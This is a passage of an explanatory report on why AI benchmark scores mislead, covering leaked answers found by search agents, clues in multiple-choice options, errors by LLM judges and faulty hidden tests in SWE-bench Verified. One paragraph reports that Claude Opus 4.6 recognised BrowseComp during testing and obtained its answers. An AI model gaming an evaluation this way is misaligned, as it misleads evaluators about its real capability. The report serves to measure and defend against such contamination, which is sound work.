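In mid-2025, Han and colleagues ran three of Perplexity's search agents on HLE, the full GPQA set and SimpleQA (4,326 short factual questions), and recorded every source the agents retrieved. They counted an attempt as contaminated if a retrieved web address contained both "huggingface" and the name of the test.

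| Test | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 3.36% | 3.44% | 3.36% |
| GPQA | 2.34% | 1.90% | 4.15% |
| SimpleQA | 1.20% | 1.11% | 0.99% |

This check misses copies on other websites and copies with unrelated names. It can also raise false alarms, since the letters "hle" appear in words such as "athlete". The rates may not apply to other companies' agents. Han and colleagues also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their search tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

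On HLE, Sonar Pro's accuracy was more than 10 points higher on the contaminated questions than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research's was more than 20 points higher. On GPQA, accuracy was no higher on the contaminated questions. Neither comparison is reliable, because the two groups of questions may differ in difficulty. For example, an agent may search longer when a question is hard and so have more chances to come across a copy.

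Han and colleagues therefore blocked Hugging Face and ran the contaminated questions again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, leaks from Hugging Face had added about half a point to the HLE score (3.4% × 15 points), or roughly 13 questions out of 2,500. That is less than HLE's standard error of about one point, but it could still decide which of two close models ranks first. The true effect may be larger, because the agents could still find answers on other sites.

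The effect on SimpleQA was smaller still. Sonar Pro answered all its contaminated questions correctly, but it got about 93% of the others right too. With *q* at 1.2%, the leaks could have added less than a tenth of a point to its score. On GPQA, leaks at the highest rate in the table, 4.15%, would add at most a quarter of a point to the score of a model that already answers 94% of the questions correctly.

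Search itself helped far more than these leaks did. Sonar Deep Research's score on HLE roughly tripled when it could search, and blocking Hugging Face removed only a small part of that gain. Restricting the agent to pages from before HLE's release had a clearer effect, but the score stayed well above its level without search. Pages that existed before the release can't be copies of the published test, so much of the gain probably came from research. The restriction was imperfect because Perplexity's filter relied on recorded page dates, which some pages lacked.

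### Exposed answers in medical tests

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions. They distinguished between search results that only pointed to test material, pages that contained the question's wording, and pages that also gave the answer. A language model decided whether a page gave the answer. Measured against human labels on one test, it found 83% of the exposed answers and raised no false alarms.

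The table shows the share of questions with an exposed answer, calculated from the team's counts. The last column gives *q*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the agent's accuracy without search.

| Test | Questions with an exposed answer | Score without search | Score with search | Most that leaks could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% | 6.7 points |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% | 0.6 points |
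| Medbullets | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% | 0.8 points |
| MedQA | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% | 0.3 points |
| HLE, medical subset | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% | 1.7 points |
| MedXpertQA | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% | 0.7 points |

Leaks could account for almost half of the 14.9 points that the agent gained from search on MedMCQA, whose questions come from Indian medical entrance exams and are widely available online. On MedXpertQA, they could account for less than one of about 12 points. These upper limits assume that the leaked questions were about as hard as the rest. Legitimate searching would have answered some of the leaked questions too, which probably makes the limits too high, but the detector also missed some exposed answers, which probably makes them too low.

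The agent didn't always answer correctly after finding the answer online. On MedXpertQA, it got 17 of the 23 questions with exposed answers right. Some websites list the options in a different order from the test, which sometimes misled the agent at first. Pages that contained the question but not the answer didn't consistently help.

Leaked answers could have added no more than two points to the agent's score on HLE, because it found exposed answers to only three of the 149 questions. Wang and colleagues say that leaks inflated performance by up to 4%, which is more than their data support. Their figure matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions, 24.8%, and its score on the 77 for which no search result pointed to test material, 20.8%. Differences in difficulty or luck could explain the rest of that gap, since a score based on 77 questions has a standard error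 of almost five points.

The other results also show why a suspicious web address is weak evidence of an inflated score. Scores on questions whose search results pointed to test material were higher than scores on the other questions in four of the six tests, and lower in two.

Google's Gemini Deep Research had the highest leakage rate on MedQA. For 60 of the first 100 questions, it visited a page that contained both the question and the answer. But it scored 99% with search and 97% without it. Because its score without search was already 97%, leaked answers could have added at most three points, or 1.8 points if the leaked questions were as hard as the others.

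An agent that finds no leaked answers to one test can still find them for another. Valyu's research agent, which seems to rely on curated sources such as PubMed, had no leaks on the same 100 questions but a leakage rate of 78% on PubMedQA.

### Blocking, reviewing and re-grading

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes how the company tries to stop models from looking up answers during HLE runs with tools. Anthropic blocks more than 70 websites and pages, both in the model's search results and in the tool that opens pages. Claude Opus 5 then reviews every transcript for answers that seem to come from HLE-specific sources, and Anthropic marks confirmed cases as wrong.

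The blocked addresses show how widely a public test can spread. They include Hugging Face and several mirrors of it, HLE's own website, its article in *Nature*, homework sites such as Course Hero, individual social media posts, and a section of the shopping site AliExpress. Anthropic also blocks web archives and a translation service because they could supply copies of blocked pages.

The model can open only web addresses that have appeared in its search results or on pages it has visited. Anthropic introduced this rule to keep the model from running code outside its test environment, but the rule also stops it from guessing the address of a copy.

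These defences can lower a score too much. Blocking all of Hugging Face or the web archives also removes legitimate sources. If a share *q* of the answers came from leaks and the model would have solved a share *a* of those questions anyway, marking every leaked answer as wrong deducts *q* from the score, although the leaks added at most *q*(1 − *a*). With *q* at 1% and *a* at 60%, the deduction is 1 point, but the leaks added at most 0.4 points.

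Running the affected questions again avoids penalising a model for questions it can answer without the leaks. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised BrowseComp, a test of web research, while taking it and obtained its answers. When the company later corrected its BrowseComp results, a better detector flagged 11 solutions in a multi-agent run for not following the intended route. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those 11 questions again, and the agents still got eight right. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, a drop of 0.24 points. Marking all 11 as wrong would have lowered it by almost 0.9 points.

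A list of blocked pages can't include every new copy, and a reviewing model can miss a leak. Han and colleagues recommend combining several filters with log checks, and publishing both the methods and the logs. Wang and colleagues would go further and have every agent search the same closed collection of documents. That would make comparisons fairer, but the test would no longer measure how well an agent handles the open web, where many users need it to work.

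### HLE scores with and without tools

The table compares HLE scores with and without tools. The figures for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, come from Wang and colleagues, and those for Claude Mythos Preview come from online notes on Anthropic's system card for that model. The other three pairs come from the September card. The last column shows the most that leaks could have added if they had affected 3.4% of the questions, as in Perplexity's logs, and no one had blocked or re-graded anything.

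| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain | Most that undefended leaks could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 25.4% | 38.6% | 13.2 points | 2.5 points |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 points | 1.5 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 points | 1.5 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 points | 1.4 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 points | 1.3 points |

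Leaks on that scale would explain only part of any model's gain. To explain all of Claude Fable 5.1's 4.1-point gain, about 10.5% of the questions would have to leak despite Anthropic's defences. The Claude models could also run code, which helps with long calculations, and some of the gain probably comes from that.

Leaks matter more when models' scores are close. Claude Fable 5.1 leads Claude Opus 5 by 4.3 points without tools but by 1.4 with them. If only one of two developers blocked leaks, the other's advantage of 1.3 to 1.5 points could create or cancel a lead of about 1.4 points.

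Scores with tools may also refer to different sets of questions. *Search-Time Data Contamination* gives 50.7% for Grok 4 Heavy, a more powerful version of Grok 4, while Wang and colleagues give 44.4%. According to the *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, people often confuse scores on the full test with scores on its text-only questions, which are generally higher. Such confusion could explain the 6.3-point difference, which is larger than leaks at Perplexity's rate could produce.

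## Clues in multiple-choice options

On a multiple-choice test, a model doesn't have to look for the right answer online, because the options include it. It only has to tell that answer apart from the wrong ones, and it may manage that without knowing the science. A blind guess on a GPQA question is right a quarter of the time. Ruling out an option or two improves the odds, and so does noticing that one option is longer than the rest. The model can also check each option against the question, which is often easier than producing an answer, just as many people who can't solve an equation can test whether a given number solves it.

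One MMLU-Pro question asks for the total change in entropy when 14 grams of nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The total is zero, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 27B this question without options in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. The model calculated only the gas's entropy change and answered 2.89 joules per kelvin. That figure is not among the ten options, so a model that can see them has a strong hint that it misread the question. Zero is also the only option without a unit.

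### Correcting a score for guesses

Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and chooses at random among four options on the rest. Its expected score is

*S* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4.

Rearranging this gives an estimate of how much the model knows:

*k* = (4*S* − 1)/3.

The GPQA experts' 65%, for example, falls to (4 × 0.65 − 1)/3, or 53%. GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% falls only to 95.1%, because a model that knows nearly all the answers rarely has to guess. With *m* options the formula is *k* = (*mS* − 1)/(*m* − 1), so a score of 65% on a ten-option test would fall to 61%.

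The correction for guessing is too small if the model can rule out some of the options. A model that knows 60% of the answers, and can rule out two of the three wrong options on every other question, will score 80% on average. Its corrected score will be 73%, which is still 13 points too high as a measure of how many answers it knows. Whether those 13 points are a distortion depends on what the test is for, since ruling out a wrong diagnosis also takes some medical knowledge.

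### Answering without the question

Researchers can measure how much the options reveal by hiding the question. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on items it had not trained on. The last column below shows their results after the guessing correction.

| Test | Score from guessing | Score from options alone | Share solved beyond guessing |
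|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level, 285 subjects) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro (image questions) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 66% |

MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of MMLU's four, which makes random guessing less likely to succeed but seems to have made the right answer easier to spot. Many of the added options were written by a model, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that such options are easier to tell apart from the original answer. In one biology question about structures that bacteria lack, the right option lists six structures and most of the others list three. GPQA's builders took explicit measures against such clues.

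These results don't mean that models normally answer a third of MMLU-Pro this way. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% from the options alone, and a model that can see the question may ignore the clues. Even a model that used them fully would benefit only on questions it couldn't otherwise answer, so the clues, like leaked answers, mostly help weaker models. If a model knew 85% of the answers, using the clues as well as the trained model did would add about 4.7 points to what it would get from guessing (31% of the remaining 15%). If it knew 40%, the gain would be almost 19 points.

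Models can also use relevant knowledge to beat chance without seeing the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the options from three tests. All of them scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 56% on ARC, a test of school science. The researchers then read 180 explanations that three models wrote while answering ARC items. Some models relied on superficial clues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often they recalled facts, rejected false statements or guessed the missing question. The guessed question matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time when the model's answer was right, and 9% of the time when it was wrong.

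Rejecting an option because spiders don't eat grass requires some biology, which is what the test should measure. A high score without the question is therefore a reason to inspect a test, but not enough to show that the test is bad. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that the models' explanations are only weak evidence of how they chose their answers, but the explanations can help question writers find faults. In one question about heat-producing reactions, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the car engine because the other three options were kitchen items. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer found the right answer without the question.

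Nananukul and Kejriwal ran a similar experiment in *From Small to Large* (2026). They gave models only the answer options from 2,576 medical questions and asked them to write the hidden questions. Qwen 3.7 Plus produced a matching question 27% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 26%. The researchers treat this as a possible sign of memorisation, but their checks suggest that the models inferred the questions. Two AI raters examined 120 of the matches and agreed that 107 could be inferred from the options and textbook knowledge. They found none that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. Telling the models which test a question came from also didn't help them complete its text.

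### The longest answer in WMDP

In tests of dangerous knowledge, clues make a model look more hazardous than it is. WMDP-Bio uses 1,273 four-option biology questions as a rough measure of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%.

O'Brien's team gave three models the answer options without the questions, and the models scored 55%, 51% and 50%. All three answered 405 items correctly, but independent random guessing would have produced only about 20 such items. The team removed those 405 items and kept the other 868 as a more robust version of the test.

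They needed this version to test whether filtering hazardous material out of a model's training data keeps the model from learning it. The table compares a model trained on unfiltered text with one trained on filtered text.

| Training text | All questions | The 405 removed questions | The 868 kept questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Filtered | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

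After correction for guessing, the filtered model appears to answer 22% of the full test from knowledge, but only 12% of the robust version. Removing the guessable questions therefore eliminates almost half of its apparent knowledge. But those questions must also have measured some biology, because the unfiltered model outscored the filtered one by 16.5 points on them and by only 9.3 on the rest.

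Filtering out questions that models can guess from the options can also miss clues. GoldenSwag, a cleaned version of the common-sense test HellaSwag, kept questions that models found harder to guess this way. Chandak and colleagues trained a model to exploit the options, and it scored 93% on the cleaned version and 87% on the original. A question that three ordinary models fail to guess may still contain a pattern that a model can learn through training.

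### The same questions without the options

A more thorough remedy is to remove the options. In this format, which Chandak and colleagues call answer matching, the model receives only the question and writes its own answer. A second model compares that answer with the correct option. HLE's short-answer questions already work this way, so clues in options affect HLE much less than they affect GPQA.

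Many multiple-choice questions, such as "Which of the following is correct?", make no sense without their options. Two of the researchers therefore reviewed all 198 questions in GPQA Diamond and kept the 126 that were specific enough to stand alone and had only one right answer. Without the options, models scored over 20% lower on those 126 than with them, and the best models in the study, which date from 2025 or earlier, scored about 60%. Models therefore still had room to improve on a test that had seemed nearly saturated, although a score of 60% on 126 questions has a standard error of more than four points.

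The ranking of the 17 models changed too. On GPQA Diamond, Microsoft's WizardLM 2 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout dropped, while several smaller commercial models, including GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, moved up. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the commercial models did better because their developers optimised them for conversation, where users rarely supply a list of options.

They also measured how well each format predicts whether a model can produce a given answer. For this they used MATH, whose answers a program can check, and a statistic called Scott's π:

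*π* = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ).

*P*ₒ is how often two methods of marking agree, and *P*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Multiple choice scored 0.26, against 0.97 for answer matching with a very small model as the grader. In 85% of the cases where multiple-choice marking was wrong, the model being tested had picked the right option but failed to produce the right answer without seeing the options.

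Two other ways of avoiding clues also did badly. Asking the model to judge each option separately gave a π of 0.43. Comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to each option, without showing it the list, gave 0.07. O'Brien's team used a version of the second method for another cleaned set of WMDP-Bio questions. The method may work better for recalling facts than for competition mathematics, where a model usually needs to write out its reasoning.

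### Replacing the right answer

Removing only the right option tests whether a model detects that it is missing. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers" in 100 questions from MedQA, which draws on the US medical licensing examination. A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice for 68 of the questions, and six models answered those 68 in both their original and altered forms.

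| Model | Correct on the original questions | Correct on the changed questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 | 57 of 68 | 8.8 points |
| o3-mini | 65 of 68 | 54 of 68 | 16.2 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 55 of 68 | 29 of 68 | 38.2 points |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 points, but the article's text and table are inconsistent about how much each model lost.

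Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through a case should do equally well on both versions, and that a drop suggests it relies on familiar patterns. But the changed question is also harder, because the model has to reject all three remaining options rather than just find one option more convincing than the others. A model that rejects a wrong option 95% of the time when judging it alone will reject all three only 86% of the time (0.95³), if its errors are independent. It would therefore lose about 14 points without having memorised anything. A rejection rate of about 81% would produce Llama-3.3-70B's much larger drop, and that rate is not implausible for a weaker model.

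Medical questions make this worse because they often ask for the best next step. When that step is removed from the options, the second best may look acceptable, and it may be reasonable for a model not to choose "none". The study didn't have doctors answer both versions, so it can't separate the added difficulty from a weakness specific to models. Still, the results suggest that models answered many questions correctly only because they could recognise the right answer among the options.

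Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, made the same substitution on a much larger scale and added three other changes. They altered 26,077 questions from exams for Polish doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory specialists. They removed all the options from some questions. In others, they removed combined options such as "answers C and D are correct", so the model had to identify every correct answer itself. The best of the 21 models, Qwen3.5-122B, scored 28.4 points lower on the altered English questions and 31 points lower on the Polish ones.

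Some of that drop comes from stricter marking. A random guess among five options is right 20% of the time, but a guess at exactly which of five statements are correct is right only about 3% of the time, because there are 31 possible answers. Removing the options also left some poor questions, even though Lasik and colleagues had selected questions that seemed answerable without options. Medical experts checked 1,200 sampled answers to the open-ended questions and rejected 167 because the question was unsuitable.

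### Medical scores with the options removed

Nananukul and Kejriwal asked 12 models the same 2,576 medical questions with and without answer options. The questions came from MedQA, MedMCQA and from MedBullets, a set for people preparing for the US medical licensing examination. The table shows results for eight of the models.

| Model | With options | Without options | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 65.9% | 23.9 points |
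| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6% | 60.7% | 28.9 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.9% | 60.0% | 28.9 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.6% | 58.9% | 29.7 points |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 48.5% | 37.6 points |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.9% | 57.1% | 27.8 points |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3% | 46.5% | 36.8 points |
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8% | 38.8% | 40.0 points |
| Average of all 12 | 82.3% | 50.9% | 31.3 points |

Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that a substantial part of the multiple-choice score measures the ability to use the options. They are probably right, but the 31-point drop overstates the size of that part. Correcting for guessing alone lowers the average from 82.3% to 76.4%, which is about six points of the drop. The researchers also removed the options from every question in the three sets, including questions that nobody could answer properly without them, so those questions must account for more of the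 drop.

Developers who convert such questions for training have found many that don't work. According to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), some MedQA questions ask for an exception or the least likely option, and others refer to a missing image, so the team excluded unsuitable questions. If a fifth of Nananukul and Kejriwal's questions were unanswerable without options, that would account for about another 15 points of the drop. The true share is unknown, so it's unclear how much of the drop reflects what the models can't do.

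The models also wrote much less when they had no options. Nananukul and Kejriwal's token counts, which include the prompts, imply that MedGemma 27B used about 1,600 tokens per question with options and 180 without. The two MedGemma models and Qwen 3.5 9B had the largest drops in score, and their token use also shrank the most, by a factor of about nine to eleven. Google built MedGemma for medicine, and the researchers suggest that medical training makes models more dependent on options. Shorter reasoning could also explain the drops, including the one for Qwen 3.5 9B, which is not a medical model.

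Removing the options also separated models that had been tied. GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus both scored 94.66% on multiple-choice MedQA. Without options, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 76.5% and Qwen 3.7 Plus scored 70.2%, a larger gap than chance would plausibly explain.

*ROUNDS* (2026) reports a similar but smaller gap for medical diagnosis, with average accuracy of 76.9% with options and 57.0% without. On one private set of skin conditions, GPT-5 mini scored 100% with options and 84.8% without, so a model with a perfect multiple-choice score can still miss about one diagnosis in seven when it has to name the condition itself.

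### The case for keeping the options

An advantage of multiple choice is that nobody has to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Free answers usually need an LLM judge, which might accept a vague answer or a response that offers several answers at once. Chandak and colleagues therefore suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside free-answer scores. A model that does well only on the free answers would then be suspect.

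Options also let test makers ask questions with several defensible answers, because the test-taker only has to find the best one listed. When Chandak and colleagues kept only the MMLU-Pro questions that worked without options, the share from law, psychology and history fell considerably. A test without options may therefore cover a narrower range of subjects, unless its makers write new questions or store several acceptable answers for each question.

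Cost is now a weaker reason to use multiple choice. Across 17 models, answer matching cost no more, even with a large model as the grader. The models wrote longer responses when given options, because they often solved the problem first and then started again if their answer wasn't listed.

The format may not matter much for a rough ranking. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, the top four models ranked in the same order with and without options, and the rank correlation across all 12 models was 0.91. But MedGemma 27B fell from fifth to eighth, so a hospital choosing between mid-ranked models could still pick the wrong one.

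Removing the options is also unlikely to keep a test useful for long. It lowers today's scores, but Akhtar and colleagues found that open-ended tests were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones.

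## How answers are graded and how the test is run

When a question has no answer options, the grader has to decide whether the model's wording means the same as the reference answer. A chemist would accept "vitamin C" for "ascorbic acid" and 0.5 for 1/2, but a program that compares text character by character rejects both, which lowers scores. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), such exact matching misses many correct answers, and so does a looser measure based on shared words. Looser rules can also raise scores by accepting wrong answers. For example, a program that ignores units would accept 5 centimetres for 5 metres.

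The grader first has to find the answer in the model's response. Kelly and colleagues delete a model's hidden reasoning before grading and give zero for an empty response, so a model that solves a problem in its reasoning but never writes out the result gets no credit.

HLE uses an LLM judge, o3-mini, to extract the final answer from a model's response and compare it with the correct answer. A judge can extract an intermediate result by mistake or misjudge whether two answers are equivalent. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) adapted HLE's instructions for another judge, which had to report the final answer it extracted, its reasoning and its verdict.

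### How grading errors move a score

Let *a* be the share of a model's answers that are correct, *r* the probability that the grader rejects a correct answer, and *f* the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The model's expected score is

observed = *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*f*.

Suppose a judge accepts 4% of wrong answers and rejects 4% of correct ones. A model that is right on 10% of the questions scores 0.10 × 0.96 + 0.90 × 0.04, or 13.2%. A model that is right on 95% scores 0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.04, or 91.4%. The same judge raises the weak model's score by 3.2 points and lowers the strong model's by 3.6, because the weak model's answers are mostly wrong and the strong model's are mostly correct.

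Real LLM judges often make one kind of error more than the other. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers checked an LLM judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers to questions about legislation. The judge's verdicts matched theirs for 88.3% of the answers. It rejected 10.8% of the answers that they would have accepted, often because an answer was consistent with the facts but not specific enough, and accepted 0.9% that they would have rejected. The researchers accepted 72% of the answers, so the share of good answers the judge rejected (*r*) was 10.8/72, or 15%, and the share of bad answers it accepted (*f*) was 0.9/28, or about 3%. The judge gave GPT-4o a score of 62.1%, almost ten points below the researchers' 72%.

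*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a much more lenient judge. The researchers built 210 responses, each containing a random selection of the ten elements in a full answer. They either left out each remaining element or replaced it with text of similar length and topic but different content. The judge credited a missing element 10.4% of the time and rejected one that was present only 0.1% of the time. The responses contained 5.45 elements on average, so the formula predicts that the judge would credit about 0.47 too many per response, close to the measured excess of 0.46.

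The table applies these error rates to the two models from the example.

| Judge | *r* | *f* | Score of a model that is right on 10% | Score of a model that is right on 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 4% | 4% | 13.2% | 91.4% |
| Strict, as on the legal questions | 15% | 3.2% | 11.4% | 80.9% |
| Lenient, as on the built responses | 0.1% | 10.4% | 19.4% | 95.4% |

The lenient judge almost doubles the weak model's score but barely changes the strong one's. The strict judge lowers the strong model's score by 14 points, which could make models seem to have plenty of room to improve on a test that is nearly solved.

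A tester who knows *r* and *f* can reverse the calculation:

*a* = (observed − *f*) / (1 − *r* − *f*).

For the strict judge's score of 80.9%, the correction gives (0.809 − 0.032)/0.818, or 95%. It requires error rates measured on similar questions and on answers from the same model. If a judge has the same error rates for two models, the gap between their scores shrinks but the better model stays ahead. If the rates differ, the worse model can score higher.

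### What makes a judge lenient or strict

Small models used as judges tend to accept too many wrong answers. *SLMJury* (2026) found that 60% to 65% of its three best judges' errors were wrong answers marked correct, though that share depends partly on how many wrong answers the judges saw. These judges also rejected some correct answers, including competition-problem solutions written in unusual notation.

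The wording of a judge's instructions can change the direction of its errors without much effect on their number, so the judge's accuracy is not enough to show how far its scores are off. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared several prompts for judges that had to classify answers as accurate or not. The judges were right 96.6% of the time with a basic prompt and 96.0% with a long prompt containing examples, over roughly 11,900 verdicts in each case. Under the basic prompt, about 330 errors were lenient and 76 were strict, which would have raised the average score by about two points. Under the long prompt, about 249 were lenient and 226 were strict, which would have raised it by only 0.2.

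The judges were also less accurate on difficult cases than they were overall. They were right only 62% to 66% of the time on answers that the researchers classed as ambiguous.

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* notes from earlier work that judges tend to give wrong answers too much credit when they have no stored answer to compare them with. Giving the judge a stored answer, as HLE does, helps with this problem, but the judge then repeats any mistakes in the answer key.

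Another common safeguard is a panel of judges, which works only if its members make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which a specialised judging model was confidently wrong. The median score from three general LLM judges was wrong in the same way in 82 of them. The panel also repeated 73 of a second specialised model's 84 confident errors. These were the models' most confident errors, which are likely to involve misleading cases, so judges probably agree less often on ordinary mistakes. Even so, agreement among three judges is much weaker evidence than it would be if they made their errors independently.

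Testers can also audit the judge's verdicts, but they often check only the answers marked wrong. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 review the answers that their judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had marked wrong. It flagged about 3% of them, or 0.3% of all responses, as possibly correct. This is good evidence that the judge rarely rejected correct answers, but it can't be used to estimate *f* because the audit left out the answers the judge had accepted.

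### The Omni-MATH study

Ballon and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge matters on Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 Olympiad-level mathematics problems from contest pages and an online forum. The test's creators had trained an inexpensive open model, Omni-Judge, to grade answers.

The team first repaired the problems. They converted each one to valid LaTeX, the code mathematicians use for typesetting, and in doing so found that some images were missing. A mathematician with PhD-level training then read every problem twice to check that it asked a question, gave enough information to be solved, and had an answer that a grader could compare with a stored one. Where something was missing, the mathematician looked for the original contest problem, sometimes with help from GPT-5.1.

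In all, the team edited 647 problems (14.6%). They also tagged 247 (5.6%) as unsuitable for this kind of grading. Of these, 115 asked for a proof, 61 involved an image, 54 asked for an estimate, and 25 were unusable, for example because they were empty or duplicates. Some had more than one tag. The 4,181 untagged problems formed the cleaned set.

The tagged problems show how a grader can penalise a good response. The stored answer to a proof problem may be only "Yes, proven", which gives the judge nothing to check the proof against. The contest's rules might award partial credit for an estimate, but the judges required an exact match. They marked one of GPT-5's estimates wrong although it would have earned 18.44 of 20 points. On 28 of the 61 image problems, GPT-5 correctly replied that it did not have enough information. Omni-Judge marked 27 of those replies wrong, and the second judge, GPT-5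 mini, marked all 28 wrong.

Five models then answered the cleaned set, and both judges graded the same answers. The table shows how far Omni-Judge's scores were from GPT-5 mini's, in percentage points, with the problems divided into quarters by difficulty.

| Problems | Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest quarter | 2.5 to 3.3 lower | 1.5 to 2.3 lower |
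| Second quarter | 3.9 to 4.7 lower | 1.4 to 2.0 lower |
| Third quarter | 5.7 to 8.7 lower | between 1.6 lower and 1.1 higher |
| Hardest quarter | 6.7 to 12.0 lower | 2.3 to 3.9 higher |

Gemini 3 Pro ranked first when GPT-5 mini graded the answers, but not when Omni-Judge did. A judge with the same error rates for every model could not have changed the order, so at least one of the two judges must have had different error rates for different models.

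To find out which judge was right, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 disagreements over GPT-5's answers. They traced 14 to faults in the test, where the stored answer was wrong or incomplete or the problem was unclear. Excluding dataset errors, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the disagreements, usually because it misjudged whether two answers were equivalent.

Some of these failures were elementary. For example, Omni-Judge rejected an answer that differed from the key only in how far a fraction had been simplified. In a harder case, the problem was to find the smallest possible value of a sum. The key gave this value as the smaller of *n* + 1 − *i* and 2*i* − 1, added up for every *i* from 1 to *n*. GPT-5 gave a simpler expression, *n*(*n* + 1)/3, rounded up. Both give 7 for *n* = 4, and the mathematicians confirmed that they are always equal. Omni-Judge rejected GPT-5's answer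 because the two expressions had different structures.

In another case, GPT-5 mini, the better of the two judges, wrongly rejected a complete answer from GPT-5. The problem asked for all pairs of positive integers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The answer key listed four pairs, but others exist, including 9 and 2, since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 mini rejected the answer because its instructions, taken from HLE, were to treat the key as correct. Omni-Judge accepted the answer, but for the wrong reasons.

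The 96.4% figure is the share of disagreements in which Omni-Judge was wrong, not the share of all its verdicts. The judges disagreed on only about 8% of GPT-5's answers, or more than 300 answers. GPT-5's total score was almost the same under both judges, so Omni-Judge's false acceptances and false rejections must have nearly cancelled out. Comparing only the totals would therefore have missed these disagreements.

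The sample also covers only one model's answers, and the mathematicians did not check cases where the judges agreed. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 come from the same developer and may share some mistakes, which would make GPT-5 mini look more reliable than it is.

The study's title suggests that the models had become too capable for the judge to grade reliably. The larger disagreements on hard problems support this, but a judge that misgrades a simplified fraction was too weak from the start. In either case, testers should name the judge when they report scores on free-response tests, and should have more than one judge review contested answers.

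### Hidden tests and remembered code

In tests of programming ability, a program grades the model's code by running it. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks based on real faults in open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the fault and the code as it was before the fault was fixed. It passes if its repair satisfies a set of tests that it isn't shown.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular details of the code and so rejected working fixes. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were missing from the task description. The remaining 5.1%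 had other faults.

In one task, the model had to make a diagram tool read the type hints in Python code. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description doesn't mention that name. A programmer who solved the problem but named the function something else would fail.

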